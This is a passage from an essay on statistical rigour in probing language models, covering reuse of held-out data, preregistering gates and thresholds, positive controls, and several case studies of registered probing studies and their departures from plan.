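Probes would use up the budget quickly, because a probe with thousands of weights often fits its training data almost perfectly and does much worse on new items. Dwork and colleagues note that the first score can come from any source, so a researcher could use the cross-validated score from the discovery data instead.

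A bigger obstacle is the amount of data the guarantee requires. The formula in their theorem requires about 5 million holdout items for 40 tests, a budget of one and an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. They don't intend the formula for direct use, and their own experiment used looser settings than the proof allows. Still, the theorem gives no assurance for a holdout set of a few hundred items.

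More recent methods return only a pass or a fail. Five such answers can form 2⁵ = 32 sequences, so a sixth probe that depends on the confirmation set only through those answers could be one of at most 32 probes. A Bonferroni correction for 32 tests then keeps the error rate for that probe at 5%.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a program that repeatedly tries to improve a classifier, with up to eight proposed changes in each of 200 rounds. The method divides the allowed error among all the histories that could have occurred. If the overall error rate is 0.05, each comparison in the first round gets about 0.0016. By the tenth round, each gets about 0.00003 if the method has accepted no changes, but only about 2 in a billion if it has accepted two. The share is smaller after two acceptances because they could have happened in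 2,304 different ways, whereas failures reveal little. None of the changes the method accepted were false improvements, compared with as many as 20.7% under other methods, and its final classifiers were almost as accurate as the best of the others.

Reusing held-out data does less harm in practice than the theory allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents search for good models on eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. Bertran and colleagues think reuse usually does little harm because successful methods can be described in a few words, which leaves little room to fit the quirks of a validation set. Reuse did lead to overfitting when they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 points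 in those searches, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data.

Their validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, many more than most confirmation sets for probes. With 5,000 examples and up to 50 attempts, their formula guarantees that the measured accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of the truth at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. With 200 examples, these margins grow to about 12 and 23 points, too wide to distinguish most probes from chance. Researchers who expect to need a second test would do better to set aside a second confirmation set at the start. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) similarly suggests that scientists use tools for safe reuse while exploring and keep a separate holdout to confirm hypotheses before publication.

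## What does fixing the gates in advance add?

A confirmation set works only if the researchers made every choice before they used it, and a finished paper rarely shows whether they did. A threshold of 0.65 looks the same whether they chose it before or after seeing the results. Preregistration creates a dated record of the tasks, gates, thresholds and analyses before anyone sees the results. Readers can then compare what the researchers did with what they planned, although the p-values don't change.

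### What to write down

The table lists what a preregistration of a gated probing study should settle, with examples for a pool of 40 tasks.

| Item | Example | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | The names and datasets of all 40 tasks | Correcting for five survivors after trying 40 tasks |
| Order of gates | Label check, then competence, then probe score | Judging the labels more kindly for tasks with high scores |
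| Thresholds | The network answers at least 70 of 100 items correctly | Lowering the bar for a promising task |
| Layer rule | Choose the layer by cross-validation on the discovery data | Reporting the best of 12 layers as if it were the only one |
| Null model | Shuffle labels among sentences of similar length | Switching to an easier comparison after a failure |
| Correction | Holm over all 40 tasks | Picking whichever correction keeps a favourite task |
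| Stopping rule | 400 test items per task and no retries | Adding items or seeds until a task passes |
| Positive control | A planted signal that the probe has to detect | Mistaking an insensitive test for evidence of absence |
| Wording for failures | Report every task as passed, not detected or inconclusive | Leaving failures out, or claiming too much from them |

If every gate has a fixed threshold, the same tasks pass whatever the order of the gates. The order matters when a gate keeps only the best few tasks, or when the people who check the labels already know the probes' scores.

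Researchers often can't choose sensible thresholds until they have seen some data. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues suggest registering in stages, where researchers first look at features of the data that reveal nothing about the outcome and then register the main test. The label and competence gates suit this approach because both come before any probe.

A plan can also include a decision tree, which sets out the analysis that will follow each possible result. Nosek and colleagues warn that such a tree can itself be biased, for example if it has researchers try one data-exclusion rule after another and stop at the first p-value below 0.05. A plan to probe the layers in turn and stop at the first that passes has the same fault. Anyone who reads the plan can spot the problem, but the p-value is still invalid.

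### A search for the paths a model didn't take

Sion tested whether a language model that chooses one of two paths also represents what is on the other. Each test case described a small network of states in which actions A and B led down separate branches to different rewards, and the model chose one action. In the main test, each branch had four steps, and the probe had to identify which of six candidates was the second state on the branch the model had rejected.

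The original target was the last state on the rejected branch. Before recording activations for the study, Sion checked 300 pilot cases and found that this state always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A probe could have found it by detecting the smallest number, so Sion changed the target.

As the plan required, Sion dropped the first model, which had 4 billion parameters, because it got only 9 of 16 short cases right, below the 70% bar. With only 16 trials this was a rough gate, since a model with a true accuracy of 80% would fail it about one time in five. Two 32-billion-parameter models also failed, at 61% and 55%. A 31-billion-parameter model got all 40 screening cases right and then passed a separate competence check.

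Sion generated 4,800 cases for development and another 4,800 for a sealed test. Cases came in pairs that differed in the rejected branch, and the probe scored a point only if it got both right. On the development data, a fixed search over 17 layers and several settings selected a probe that scored 0.030, compared with 0.028 for guessing. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice of action scored 0.156. The probe was therefore likely to fail the sealed test, but under the plan Sion couldn't change the probe.

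For the sealed test, the plan required at least 180 usable pairs from at least 100 families of related cases. The probe also had to beat four baselines, each by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay above zero. Sion had 293 pairs from 200 families. The probe scored 0.020 (6 pairs), and the text-and-choice baseline scored 0.195 (57 pairs). The probe beat only one of the four baselines, and Sion recorded the hypothesis as "not met".

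Sion then looked for the reason, using only the development data and labelling the results as exploratory. The probe couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action. It compared the model's activations with a fixed vector for each state's name, which was a poor way to recognise the names. When Sion instead used the activations from where the model read each name, the score for the rejected branch rose to 0.69.

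However, each case had only two states at the second step, so a probe could identify the state on the chosen branch and pick the other. A control that did this scored 0.82. Sion had already written a plan to confirm the improved probe on new data, but suspended it before generating that data.

The next design removed this shortcut. The rejected branch now split into two parts, only one of which ended in a reward, and the rewarded part differed between paired cases. The probe had to identify the rewarded part, so guessing would be right half the time. On the first 2,000 cases, its accuracy was 0.479.

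This time the plan included a positive control, a test of something the probe should find if it works at all. The probe had to pick the first state on the chosen branch from 12 candidates, with a pass mark of 0.80. It scored 0.399, so Sion called the result for the rejected branch inconclusive.

Sion added 3,000 cases and used the positive control to choose a better layer. The probe then passed the control with a score of 0.886, but its accuracy on the rejected branch was only 0.521 (95% interval 0.480 to 0.557, p = 0.18). Sion ended the study without another sealed test because 600 families would have given only about 35% power to detect an advantage of 0.02. By a normal calculation, 80% power would take about 1,900 families.

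### Failed, absent or not measurable

The probe failed the sealed test under the rules Sion had set. The verdict is final, because Sion can't use the sealed cases for another test, but it applies only to that probe. On the same sealed data, a probe of the same type identified the first state on the chosen branch 19% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A probe that insensitive provides little evidence about what the model represents. The plan for the sealed test set a minimum sample size but included no positive control, so the test could not return "inconclusive" on the grounds that the probe was too insensitive.

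The probe that scored 0.479 had just failed its positive control, so it couldn't measure the signal. The signal wasn't measurable in the 4-billion-parameter model either, because the model did the task too poorly for a negative probe result to mean much.

None of Sion's results shows that the signal is absent. The score of 0.521 comes closest, since its interval makes an accuracy above about 0.56 unlikely for this probe. A claim of absence needs a limit, set in advance, below which a signal would be too small to matter. If Sion had set that limit at 0.55, the upper end of the interval would have been slightly above it, so the result would not have supported absence. Both positive controls also concerned the chosen branch, and the model may encode the rejected branch in a way that the probe detects less well.

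Planting signals of known strength gives a better idea of what a probe could have missed. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed a 4-billion-parameter model while it wrote out its reasoning, just before it first named a wrong candidate. The probe identified the model's final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. When they added the right answer's vector to the activations, the probe's accuracy was 31.7% with a tenth of the full dose and 24.9% with a thirtieth. Any signal of this form was therefore probably weaker than a thirtieth of the full dose, although the probe could have missed a stronger signal of another form.

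A positive control has to test the same procedure that gave the negative result. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) studied whether language models use intermediate values that they never write down. One test replaces the part of the activations that encodes such a value and checks whether the answer changes. In one small transformer trained for the purpose, the replacement changed the answer in 97% of cases, so the model clearly used the value. A version of the test that first removed directions shared with other quantities gave the result "not used" for the same model.

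A negative verdict can also be worded too strongly. Han and colleagues renamed one of their possible verdicts from "No Early Belief" to "Final-Answer Signal Not Detected" because the first name implied evidence of absence.

### What other studies recorded

For *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) registered hypotheses, pass criteria and analyses on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, before collecting data. The study tested whether language models arrange numbers, durations and distances by ratio, so that 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. The activations fitted this pattern better than even spacing at every layer in the main analysis. Of the seven registered hypotheses, only this one met its criterion in both main models. Cacioli also reports the other six, including one that was "non-evaluable" because both models compared durations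 and distances no better than chance.

An appendix lists the departures from the plan, the most important of which concerns durations and distances. Cacioli planned to switch to a single unit if the models didn't represent equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, as similar. The check showed that they didn't, but Cacioli never ran the single-unit version, arguing that it wouldn't have changed the overall verdict on behaviour. Cacioli accepts that the omission weakens the claim that the models represent durations in an orderly way but can't compare them, because they may have failed only at converting units.

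In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) studied whether a model that reads a description of an object represents the object's name, and whether this differs when the model can't produce the name. Cárdenas Piepereit kept the plan in an internal file and fixed its contents with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if even one character of the file changes.

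The plan was to compare objects the model couldn't name but could match to the right description with objects it could neither name nor match. For two of the three models, the second group contained only five or six objects, which triggered a stopping rule. Cárdenas Piepereit then compared the first group with objects the model named correctly. This changed the hypothesis, but Cárdenas Piepereit knew only the group sizes at that point and hadn't taken the main measurements from the activations. The change was therefore unlikely to favour a particular result.

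The plan, its hash, the scripts and the raw results are now in Zenodo, a public archive. Anyone can check that the plan matches the hash and compare the plan with the paper. However, a hash contains no date, so it can't prove that the plan came before the results unless someone published the hash when the plan was written.

Shalev Merin gives the status of every analysis in a table. "Pre-registered" means that, before the run, Shalev Merin froze the thresholds and possible verdicts in a commit (an entry in the code's version history). Other labels mark pilots, exploratory analyses, and analyses added after earlier results, with or without a rule written in advance. An analysis is "unscorable" if its accuracy gate or positive control fails.

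One of Shalev Merin's tests failed its positive control, in which a model was about to write the value the test was meant to find. Shalev Merin then designed a new test and set its threshold using 420 simulated cases in which no model had computed the value. The new test passed a fresh control in one model. A second model solved 78% of its problems, just below the required 80%, so Shalev Merin replaced that model with a third, in which the test also passed. According to the table, Shalev Merin chose the third model after seeing the first controls' results, but the test was already frozen.

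Han and colleagues kept a time-stamped record of their rules and amendments but didn't make it public, so they call their analyses "pre-specified" instead of preregistered. They originally planned to compare two models on two tasks. After some probes failed to learn in small trial runs, they added a gate requiring probes to improve during training.

For one model and task, only 2 of 12 probes met the new requirement, and Han and colleagues reported no result. For another, 11 of 12 met it. They then wrote a new protocol for that case, which reported the check without requiring a pass. They fixed this protocol before looking at the confirmation results and labelled the result exploratory. In a third case, a training check from the original design failed, and they did not relax it or calculate any accuracies. They point out that a probe's failure to train isn't evidence that the information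 is missing.

The table compares what an outsider can verify in each study.

| Subject of the study | Where the rules are | What an outsider can check | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, durations and distances | Public registry | The date of the plan and how the paper differs from it | That nobody looked at the results before registering |
| Names of objects | Internal file with a hash, later archived | That the plan matches its hash, and how the paper differs from it | The date of the plan |
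| Intermediate values | Commits, summarised in the paper | The stated status of each analysis | That the labels match the commits |
| Final answers during reasoning | Private record | Whether the paper's account is consistent | The dates and contents of the rules, and that the paper reports every change |
| Unchosen paths | Protocols, decision records and hashes on GitHub | That the files match their hashes, and how the paper differs from them | That nobody opened the sealed data early |

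Sion describes the seal on the test data as a procedural safeguard, which an administrator could have bypassed.

### Can a test be valid without preregistration?

Nosek and colleagues argue that preregistration can help readers see how many tests the researchers ran and whether the data influenced which tests they chose, even if the researchers later depart from the plan. In one example, a psychologist plans to test 100 infants but can recruit only 60, some of whom fall asleep. If the psychologist reports these changes, readers can judge how much they matter, which would be much harder without an original plan.

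The researchers must also report every registered result, because one success in 20 registered experiments may well be due to chance.

Nosek and colleagues acknowledge that there isn't yet enough experimental evidence that preregistration makes results more reproducible. In a study they cite of papers from preregistered research, 40% left out at least one experimental condition and 70% left out at least one outcome. Registration made it possible to count these omissions, though it didn't prevent them.

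Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, reject a claim that other researchers have used to argue for preregistration, that a hypothesis test may use the data only once. An ordinary t-test uses the data several times. Its statistic is

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n),

where μ₀ is the mean under the null hypothesis. The sample mean x̄, the standard deviation s and the sample size n all come from the same data. The test is valid because its cutoffs come from the distribution of t, which already allows for the uncertainty in s.

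Devezer and colleagues argue that a test is valid if researchers use the right distribution, however many times they use the data, so preregistration isn't necessary for validity. They also dispute that exploratory research is poor statistics. Sion's study supports them on this point, because its exploratory work revealed both the insensitive probe and the shortcut through the chosen branch.

However, their argument doesn't make the ordinary p-value valid for a task that passed the gates. Devezer and colleagues say that a test may need to condition on an earlier analysis if researchers used that analysis to decide something about the test, such as which groups to compare. Conditioning is necessary when the earlier analysis contains information about the quantity being tested. A gate on the probe's score usually contains such information, so a later test on the same items needs a conditional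 p-value.

For probing, the two positions are therefore closer than they seem. If published code specifies the search exactly, researchers can compute a valid p-value whether or not they registered the search, but an informal search still requires new data and a test fixed in advance. Registration is useful even when the code is public, because the code may include only the search the researchers settled on and not the others they tried.

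### When a registered gate is a bad gate

A gate fixed in advance can still be flawed. For the redesigned pairs, Sion first planned to count how often the probe got both cases right, and to treat 25% as the chance level. This would be correct if the two answers were independent. But the right answer always switches between the paired cases, so an uninformed probe that also switches its answer gets both right half the time and both wrong otherwise, scoring 50%. When Sion simulated probes like this, the rule gave a false positive every time.

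Sion found the error before recording activations for the new design and switched to measuring accuracy on single cases against 50%. The new rule gave false positives in 2.2% to 2.5% of simulated datasets, within its 2.5% limit. If nobody had noticed the error, the preregistration would have made a meaningless result look more credible.

A bad gate can also reject a real effect. Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether inserting the activations from an object's description into another prompt made the object's name more likely. The plan required the description to work better than several controls, one of which inserted the vector for the name itself. That control supplies the answer, so in later layers it's bound to do better than the description. Cárdenas Piepereit dropped it from the criterion after a trial with six objects, and reported the verdicts with and without it. Dropping it didn't change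 the verdict for any of the nine combinations of model and description type.

Cacioli registered a test of whether changing a model's representation of magnitude would change its answers about which number is larger. Both models failed the test, but they had answered 97.6% and 99.4% of the prompts correctly, which left almost no room for an effect. In an exploratory version with harder prompts, changes at an early layer of one model shifted the probability of its answers by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of changes in random directions. It is therefore more likely that the registered test could not measure the effect than that there was no effect.

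These examples support trying gates on null tasks and planted signals before registering the gates. Researchers can still correct a mistake they discover later if they record the date and the reason. If they have already seen the results, they should report the verdict under both the old rule and the new one.

Simulations can't reveal a confound that nobody thought to include, and repeating the study won't necessarily reveal it either. Devezer and colleagues simulated regressions in which measurement error biased the estimates, and under some conditions the same wrong result appeared almost every time.

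### What a private record can prove

Outsiders can't tell from a private record how many other plans the researchers wrote. Someone who freezes ten plans, each with an independent 5% chance of a false positive, has a 40% chance of getting at least one false positive to publish. For a similar reason, Nosek and colleagues don't count one website as a registry, because it lets users keep completed plans private forever and choose which ones to reveal.

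Private records can still help researchers, who may misremember what they planned once they know the results. The first draft of *Before the Word* left out a registered check on whether the models had less information about the names they failed to produce. Cárdenas Piepereit added it after an internal review. On one measure, all three models did have less information about those names, which changes how to interpret the comparison between the groups. Without a written plan, the omission would have been much harder to notice.

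Publishing a hash of the plan before running the study would establish the plan's date without revealing its contents. It wouldn't prevent someone from publishing ten hashes and later revealing only one plan, unless readers could see all ten and link them to the same person.

In probing, a researcher could look at the results before publicly registering a plan, because the models and datasets are often already public and a probe can take only seconds to train. For existing data, Nosek and colleagues advise asking who has already seen the data and what those people have told others. This possibility matters less when the result is unfavourable, since few researchers would design a plan to get a score of 0.020 against a baseline of 0.195.

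A stronger safeguard is to use test data that didn't exist at registration. For generated tasks like Sion's, researchers could register the generator and take its random seed from a later public lottery draw. For natural text, they could register the rules for choosing and labelling sentences, then apply them to documents published after registration.
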